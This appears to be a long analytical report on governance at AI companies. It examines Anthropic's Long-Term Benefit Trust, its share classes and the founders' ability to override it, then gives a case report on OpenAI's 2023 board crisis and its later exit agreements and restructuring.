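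The trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows for trusts that serve a goal instead of particular beneficiaries. Its goal is to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects, and the trustees must use their powers to that end. Even a trustee with no financial stake in Anthropic must therefore give some weight to shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore those interests when they decide safety and security issues at OpenAI.

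At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money, and Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. But Zinner found that the final prospectus sets an additional approval requirement for one of those four. If that approval has to come from someone outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

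The trustees also have the right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning does not let the trustees veto the step, so a trustee who objected would have to act through the directors.

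### How trustees are chosen and paid

Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first five trustees. Serving trustees now appoint new ones by majority vote, and a trustee can serve any number of one-year terms.

Management can influence these appointments but does not vote on them. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views. According to Zinner, the final prospectus requires advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. At least one founder will therefore learn of each proposed trustee before the appointment. The notice does not let her block a candidate, but trustees who want good relations with the company may avoid anyone she dislikes.

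The larger a trustee's fee, the more attractive it could make another term. If the fee were $300,000 a year, five one-year terms would bring in $1.5 million, which would matter a great deal to a trustee on an ordinary academic salary but little to a wealthy one.

The prospect of a job at Anthropic is probably a stronger temptation. Daniela Amodei, the company's second-highest-paid executive, received $16.4 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. That is about 55 times the fee in this example. Other executives may earn far less, but a trustee hoping to follow Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar into management would have much more to lose by annoying the founders than one hoping for another year's fee. A rule that former trustees must wait two years before working for Anthropic would largely remove this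 tie, with little downside.

### Five kinds of shares

The listing in November 2026 left Anthropic with five classes of stock. The table follows the company's prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
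| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Classes T and F each consist of a single share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, and that a co-founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes. All seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their Anthropic wealth, and without the special share they would gradually lose control as they did so.

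A majority of the co-founders directs the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, as Popular AI (2026) also notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need the support of two of the other five to direct the 50.1%, as long as all seven remain members. The other five are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

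According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their stock. These votes are in addition to the LLC's.

The Class T share has no expiry date, but the Class F share lasts until the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Reuters reports that the count includes founders "or their successors", so the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers. When the Class F share ends, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

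Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the board. It has used the resulting exemption to place Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on the nominating committee, which helps choose directors and would otherwise consist of independent directors. The trust was designed to restrain management, but it gives Anthropic the legal basis for this appointment. The exemption does not require the appointment, and Anthropic could replace her with an independent director at any time.

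The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so no founder or shareholder-elected director sat on the committee. Neither man is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan runs a business whose products regulators can reject on safety grounds. As with the full board, it is unclear whether a release decision would have to go to this committee.

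### Who can change or override the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders can impose it without the trustees' consent.

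Anthropic calls the last of these a "failsafe", needed because the trust is an experiment that might go wrong. The failsafe allows changes to the trust's powers as well as its procedures. Shareholders who took away the trust's right to elect directors would in effect abolish it, even if the trustees stayed in office.

The size of this supermajority was unclear until Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined an earlier version of the company's charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under that version, changing the charter's terms on the trust from November 2025 would require 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own. Alternatively, the terms could be changed by a vote of the founders' shares together with at least half of the Series A shares, which went to some of the earliest investors, and at least 75% of the other voting preferred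 stock. The thresholds were lower before that date.

These thresholds are a reasonable guide to the trust agreement of that period, because Morley and colleagues explain that the agreement, the charter and the related contracts all used the same amendment procedures. They are not a reliable guide to the rules after the listing, because none of the five current classes is preferred stock, so the alternative vote could not have survived in its old form.

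The September 2026 charter, the last major version before the listing, did not itself let shareholders override the trustees. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. loops also noted that the trust was apparently a party to a separate voting agreement, which might limit its choice of directors.

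The trust agreement is now public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, along with the founders' agreement. Popular AI says Class E stock gives employees a vote on specified protections, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If he is right, the listing changed whose support founders would need to weaken the trust, from many investors under the old charter to their own staff.

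The old 85% rule shows how much the Class F share could help the founders. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If their votes were only proportional to their shares, they would have needed nearly every other large voting shareholder to reach 85%. With 50.1% guaranteed, they would still need another 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote, including their own shares.

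The division of votes also protects the trust from outside shareholders. They have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach any supermajority of it without the founders.

### Worked example: the trust's directors block a release

Suppose the safety and risk committee concludes that a new model is too dangerous, and the trust's four directors want to hold it back for 90 days, but the founders object. Based on the earlier estimates for Anthropic's computing contracts, the delay might cost the company $1.7 billion to $5 billion in sales. If the share price fell by 10% from the $83 offer price, each co-founder's stake would lose about $2 billion. Most of that loss would fall on the causes they have promised their money to.

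The directors first have to bring the decision to the board. Executives normally decide on releases, and the prospectus denies the trust and its trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. If executives can go ahead unless the board stops them, the four directors must pass a motion to block a release. All four must vote for it, because the three directors elected by shareholders would presumably vote against it.

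If the motion passes by four votes to three, the founders have several possible responses.

| What the founders try | Whose agreement they need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Voting out the trust's directors | Only the trust can remove them | Fails |
| Replacing one of the other three directors | Four of the seven co-founders | The board is still split four to three |
| Winning over one of the trust's directors | That director | The release goes ahead |
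| Asking the trust to replace a director | The trustees | The release goes ahead if the new director supports it |
| Changing the trust's powers | Employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trust may lose its majority |

Enlarging the board would not help the founders either. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board, so adding seats for the founders would require adding seats for the trust.

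The easiest response is to win over one director. The result would look like an ordinary board decision and leave no trace of a conflict between the trust and the founders. The trustees could replace the director who switched, but probably too late to stop the release. The trust's ability to block a model therefore depends heavily on how firmly its directors hold their views before the dispute begins. The ban on owning shares applies to trustees but not to these directors.

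Changing the trust would be slower and much more public. A listed company needs time to organise a shareholder vote, and a 90-day delay might end before the founders won one. But the threat of a vote could be enough, because trustees who expected to lose might give way to save the trust's powers for a later dispute, as in the model of a veto that is not worth using.

Employees would then decide how credible the threat was. Many of them own ordinary shares and would lose money if the price fell. Some also joined Anthropic for its commitment to safety, and might side with the trust if its directors could explain the danger. According to Rijo, Class E stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a competitor, so anyone who did so in protest, on either side, would lose that vote.

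The four directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he might still help direct 50.1% of the general vote through Founder LLC. Reuters lists quitting, death, selling too many shares and removal for "cause" among the ways to lose a place in the LLC, and dismissal simply for disagreeing with the board might not count as "cause".

If the same dispute had arisen before the listing, while Jay Kreps's seat was empty, the directors would have split three to three, and Dario Amodei could have used his casting vote to defeat the motion. The value of his shares would probably not have counted as a conflict of interest, because every shareholder would have gained in the same way.

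### Is the trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do "anything that stockholders don't like." The only public accounts came from the company, its lawyers and a Vox article. They disclosed that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large that supermajority had to be. If a few big investors and the founders could easily reach it, the trust would have power only for as long as they approved of what it did.

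The charter contained no easy override, which reassured him only slightly. He wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that all his concerns still stood in some form and that "absence of badness is a small positive update."

Anthropic argues that the trust has real influence through the board. The directors select the chief executive and make the most important decisions, and most of them answer to the trustees. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks. The trustees see the company's reports on the risks of its models, so they can learn of problems before the public does. This gives them an advantage over an outside regulator or an ordinary shareholder.

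The defence is weaker on the independence of the trustees' information, because Anthropic's own staff write those reports. The trustees can request resources as well as information, which should let them commission an outside review of an important report.

Press reports have sometimes made the trust sound stronger than it is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trustees can do this indirectly, by electing directors who vote against management. They have no general right to block a decision themselves, according to the prospectus. The article also criticizes the trust's terms as undisclosed, which was true at publication, but the terms were disclosed four days later.

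The later documents confirm part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. The override exists, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders, whose plans the trust might need to stop, are best placed to use it. But the trust is not "powerless". It can elect and keep directors whom outside investors dislike, and they can do very little about it. It can also force founders who want to overrule it to ask their employees openly for support. That would be embarrassing at a company that advertises its commitment to safety, and some employees might refuse.

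### The record since 2023

The trust has been slow to use its powers. According to Stein-Perlman, it became entitled to appoint a majority of the board in November 2024. By then it had appointed only one director, Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent and had joined that May. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined a year after Kreps. Liddell and Narasimhan joined in 2026, and Narasimhan's appointment on April 14 gave the trust's directors a majority.

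That majority lasted less than seven weeks, until Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. A careful search for a replacement takes time, especially for someone without competing business interests, but the trustees could have appointed an interim director in the meantime.

The trust has had as much trouble filling its own seats. Its first members were Shah, the economist Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson and Paul Christiano. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust then had three members until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025.

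Both departures count in favour of the trust's handling of conflicts, because Matheny and Christiano gave up their seats before anyone had shown that their other work influenced them. But the trust lost its only specialist in aligning AI with human interests when Christiano left, and it has not appointed another. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but the four serving at the listing came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

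Trustees have also come and gone quickly. Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, stayed for about seven months. Ben Bernanke joined in the summer and Christopher Stubbs in October. When the company listed its shares, only Shah remained from the original five, and half of the trustees had served for less than six months. New trustees depend more on management to explain the technology and the company's past decisions. They may also see problems that people with years at the company no longer notice, but this helps more if they have colleagues who know where to look.

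There is no public evidence that the trust has opposed management. It has not announced a disagreement, removed a director or said that it changed a decision about a model. The trustees may have done much in private, since their job includes advising executives. Outsiders can judge only the trust's appointments, which suggest that the trustees saw little urgency in securing a board majority.

Anthropic could inform the public better without revealing trade secrets if the trust published a short yearly report on how often it met, whether it had used outside experts, and how many times it had formally asked the board to reconsider something. Kolter's testimony about two delays at OpenAI gave the public more evidence of oversight than the trust has given in three years.

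### Did the listing strengthen the trust?

Anthropic's board is better protected from outside investors than the board of a typical public company. Activist shareholders, hostile bids and campaigns to replace directors cannot easily reach it. According to the prospectus, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Investors also lost the separate right to elect a director that they had before the listing.

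The listing also made the trust agreement public, so outsiders can now check the trust's powers against a legal document instead of relying on the company's description. The trust should become more powerful over time, because its share never expires and the founders' special share eventually will. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's terms on the company's public benefit purpose even if the Class T share passed to someone not bound by the company's mission.

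The opposing case is that the founders are more likely than investors to fight the trust over a release. They run the company, decide when its models are ready, and each own shares worth about $20 billion. They have also gained a majority of the general vote and, on Mowshowitz's reading, can now overrule the trust without any outside investor's support.

The trust exists in case the founders cannot be relied on to put safety first, and the listing has made them harder to stop if that happens. On balance, the listing therefore weakened the trust where it matters most, at least until the founders leave. The founders' supporters would reply that the founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly over safety, and that their votes protect the mission from investors who care about it less. That may well be true in 2026, but the trust is hardly needed if the founders can be relied on.

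With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could try to regain some of this power by passing a board rule that no model above a stated level of risk may go on sale without the board's approval. The four directors would then no longer need a majority to stop such a model, because executives would need one to release it.

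## Case report: the removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed management, so nobody knows how they would fare in a conflict with the founders. OpenAI's directors had such a conflict in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday.

### The board's powers

The directors began with about as much legal power as overseers can have. They ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Neither Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, nor the venture capital firms had a seat on the board. Investors also could not vote directors out (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Microsoft had a veto over certain "Major Decisions",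 according to court documents that GeekWire examined. The documents mention mergers and changes to the company's structure, but not the choice of chief executive.

Three of the board's six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) stated that its independent directors held no equity. Sutskever had about $4 billion of vested shares, according to *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026). He and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman, so three of the four who voted for the dismissal held no equity.

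The board had recently shrunk. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors left. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. According to testimony by Toner quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), they considered AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, while Altman generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background.

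In April 2023 Altman also suggested that D'Angelo should leave because his chatbot product, Poe, gave him a conflict of interest. Toner testified that the directors had already agreed on a test for unacceptable conflicts, and that Poe passed it because D'Angelo's company did not train its own advanced models. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Whether or not she was right, executives can use a conflict-of-interest rule against an overseer they find inconvenient.

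### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed their decision to remove Altman and told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day and immediately published a statement. GeekWire reports that Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

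By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that he could not name, though Microsoft's veto over mergers may have been one.

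On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday he told Bloomberg that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI would be welcome too.

By Monday night more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to Confino. The signers included Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him.

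The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an outside investigation.

### Why the directors dismissed him

In its public statement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. Most of the detail emerged through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

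McCauley was more specific. Under questioning, she agreed that six complaints about Altman had contributed to the decision:

- He delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He wrongly claimed that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review.
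- He did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
- He falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety review.

The lawyer questioning her supplied most of the wording of these complaints, and Altman disputes the general picture. He testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT's release was a "research preview" of existing technology, but he accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about it. McCauley and Toner learned of the release from Twitter. Directors also worried about his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he had not disclosed to them.

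The directors relied partly on a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the outside directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to" developing safe artificial general intelligence, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). Sutskever later admitted that much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review.

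Murati stood by the main complaint under oath. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony makes the memo more credible but does not independently confirm it, because she was its main source.

### How far safety was at issue

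After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and was not caused by worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances.

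That conclusion and McCauley's account can both be true, even though three of her six examples involve safety reviews and another concerns a safety expert. The directors believed they could not rely on what Altman told them, including whether anyone had checked a model before its release. Safety was therefore one of the main subjects of the dispute over honesty, but the directors did not dismiss Altman to prevent a particular danger.

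WilmerHale had more evidence than anyone else who has described these events, but it reported to a committee of new directors. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the same settlement that restored Altman. McCauley had doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Taylor had known Altman for a long time and Altman had previously proposed him for the board. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to question either man's independence.

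WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately in its statement and had the power to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the safety-review incidents.

The trial did not settle the matter either. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

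### Four sources of financial pressure

OpenAI's employees were weeks away from being able to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had offered to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to end in early December. Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday that buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

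During the crisis Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Spread over 750 people, $25 billion is about $33 million each, although senior staff presumably held much more than the rest. Employees could see without being threatened that Altman's dismissal might cost them a lot of money.

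Microsoft's hiring offer greatly reduced the money OpenAI employees stood to lose by leaving. An employee who quit on principle might have lost a fortune in OpenAI shares, but Microsoft estimated that it would spend about $25 billion to match the pay and equity of those who came. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, also offered to match their pay. Nadella testified that he feared the staff would go to competitors, and said "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

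Toner's testimony is the best evidence that this offer affected the board. She said it "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission and "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Toner had no shares in OpenAI, so Microsoft's money influenced her decision by changing what other people could do.

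There is less evidence of threats from other investors. They could refuse future funding or criticise the board in public, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted cryptic messages online. But according to Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023), they had far less potential influence than Microsoft, and it came mostly through employees who wanted to sell shares.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had built supercomputers for OpenAI and supplied its cloud services, and could have crippled the company by withdrawing them. No testimony shows that Microsoft threatened to do this, and Nadella said during the crisis that he planned to keep working with OpenAI. Cutting it off would also have hurt Microsoft. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams and taken what Nadella called "a massive dependency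 on OpenAI". The computers probably mattered more as support for Microsoft's hiring offer than as a threat. They made the offer credible because Altman's team would need an enormous amount of computing power to continue its work, and Microsoft already had it.

### Microsoft and the new board

Microsoft also influenced who would replace the departing directors. Altman texted Nadella to ask about possible candidates, and in one case Nadella replied only "No". He testified that he opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft. He mostly suggested general business leaders, explaining, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

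Musk's lawyers chose these messages to support their case, and the messages make Microsoft's influence look greater than it was. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its advice, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "too risky" to let Summers help decide Altman's future, but Summers joined the board anyway. Still, the nonprofit's directors had lost a dispute with its chief executive, who was asking the largest investor which new directors it would accept.

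### Why employees signed

Employees had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many had expressed loyalty to Altman and Brockman before Microsoft announced its offer on Sunday, according to an email Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

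Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. According to a Sarkari Forms report on her testimony, she believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She therefore signed to preserve the company, and perhaps its safety work, not because she judged that Altman had been honest.

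Other employees later described the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. They said they did not want to work at Microsoft, which one called "the biggest and slowest" of the large technology companies, and would have preferred other AI start-ups. This makes the threat to join Microsoft less convincing in hindsight, but not the threat to leave OpenAI, and the directors could not safely assume that 700 people were bluffing.

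### How the episode fares on the four questions

Financial interests and safety conflicted only partly in this case. The directors were trying to restore honest oversight, which they thought necessary for safety, but no one had asked them to give up revenue by delaying a model. The financial cost became clear after they had removed the chief executive.

Four directors dismissed Altman, and their decision lasted four days. The nonprofit's board kept its legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but three of the four directors lost their seats. They won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman had to accept an investigation, and he and Brockman initially returned without board seats.

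The model of a veto that others may reverse helps explain why the directors acted and then gave way. In the earlier example, a veto against a harm of 20 was not worth trying at a 90% chance of reversal, because the expected benefit was only 2. At a 10% chance, the expected benefit would be 18, and the directors would go ahead. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The directors seem to have acted as if the chance of reversal was much closer to 10% than to 90%.

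The model needs one change to fit what happened next. Nobody had the legal power to reverse the dismissal, so the directors could have refused to yield. But if nine tenths of the work had continued at Microsoft under Altman, keeping him out of OpenAI would again have prevented a harm of only 2, and the nonprofit would have been left in control of very little. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. That position is defensible if the dangerous work stops when the company collapses, but much harder to defend if the researchers move to a company with no such board.

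### Did money defeat the board?

The strongest evidence that financial pressure influenced the board is that its directors gave in even though they held no shares. Toner described how Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees strengthened their threat to quit, and the employees had billions of dollars at stake in Altman's return. Fortune (2023) concluded that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had "shrewdly forced the board's hand".

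Sutskever's behaviour is harder to interpret. He voted for the dismissal despite holding $4 billion in shares, contrary to a simple theory of financial bias. He then changed sides when the company and his fortune appeared to be collapsing. He testified that he was not worried about his equity and wanted to save OpenAI, calling his reversal "a Hail Mary". Saving OpenAI would also protect his shares, so the reversal cannot show which motive mattered more. When he testified, he still held a stake worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but he did not retract his criticism of Altman.

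There is also good evidence that the directors' own mistakes caused their defeat. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, giving Altman a chance to respond or warning important partners. Sutskever blamed haste, inexperience and "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

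Some of the secrecy was understandable, because Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". But this does not explain why the directors said so little after they removed him. They had a 52-page memo and several specific complaints about safety reviews, yet Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation. Employees had to decide whether to side with a chief executive they knew, with only a one-line accusation against him to go on.

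A third view is that employees and investors corrected a bad decision. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city", and WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal offers some support. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because most signatories had not seen the memo and could not judge whether Altman had misled the board. They did know whether OpenAI could function without him, but it could not in large part because they were threatening to leave.

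Poor preparation and financial pressure probably both mattered. If the directors had secured Murati's support and published a few well-checked examples to explain their decision on the Friday, fewer employees might have signed and Microsoft might have waited. By Monday, with staff threatening to leave and Microsoft ready to employ them, a better explanation would probably have come too late. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the share sale or with a better-prepared board, so how much each cause mattered is a matter of judgement.

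The episode also may not predict what would happen if overseers blocked a model, which OpenAI's safety committee can now do without dismissing anyone. Blocking a model could also reduce the value of employees' shares, but employees would still have their chief executive, and they might find it much harder to unite against a delay than against the loss of a leader.

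## Case reports since 2023: restructurings, dismissals and withheld models

OpenAI's employees helped defeat its board in November 2023, partly because they stood to lose a lot of money in shares. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had also been using those shares to keep former employees quiet.

### The exit agreements

Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

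The agreements put pressure on the people who could have warned the overseers, though they did not affect the overseers' own money. Suppose ten researchers leave in a year, and four of them think the company's safety tests are inadequate. If all ten sign, the directors hear no complaints from them, just as they would if nobody had been worried. Directors who do not know about the agreement have no reason to suspect that it explains the silence. They can still ask current staff, but those staff have salaries and careers to protect, so people who have just left are often the better source. *OpenAI Exodus* describes the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were among several safety researchers leaving OpenAI at the time.

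OpenAI abandoned the policy within a week. Altman wrote on May 18 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. His signature does not prove that he knew, since people do sign long legal documents without reading them. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024) describes the abandoned policy as one that "cancelled the equity" of people who spoke out. That is slightly overstated, because nobody is known to have lost shares. The threat alone may have been enough to keep people quiet.

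Management made this decision under pressure from a journalist and from a former employee who was prepared to lose his shares. The nonprofit's board could have ordered the change, but there is no public sign that it found the clause or demanded its removal. The case therefore counts as a correction prompted from outside, and as far as anyone knows, the change is still in effect.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. California's SB 53 made part of this compulsory for large developers from January 2026. These developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. They also may not use contracts to stop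 those employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

### The attempt to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, OpenAI strengthened its safety committee while preparing to weaken the nonprofit behind it. Fortune (2024) reported in the middle of the month that Altman would leave the Safety and Security Committee and that the committee would gain the authority to delay launches. About a week later, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. A committee of the nonprofit's board could hardly have kept its authority over launches at such a company without the company's agreement.

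In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a new company to run the business while the nonprofit received shares and did charitable work in fields such as health, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to supply as much money as it wanted. This was a reasonable description of the market, but it was not clear from this why giving investors ordinary shares had to end the nonprofit's control.

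Musk, who opposed the restructuring, was already suing OpenAI when a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The board rejected the offer. In March, a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while Musk's case continued, but offered an early trial. In April, twelve former employees filed a brief in the case supporting nonprofit control, and the Not For Private Gain campaign asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The campaign argued mainly that the nonprofit had a legally enforceable duty to put its mission first and that the new company would not have one.

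The two attorneys general had more power over the plan than any of these objectors. A charity's directors cannot simply give its assets away, and an attorney general can go to court if the directors accept too little for the assets or abandon the purpose for which donors gave. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with its main assets in California, so it had to satisfy both states.

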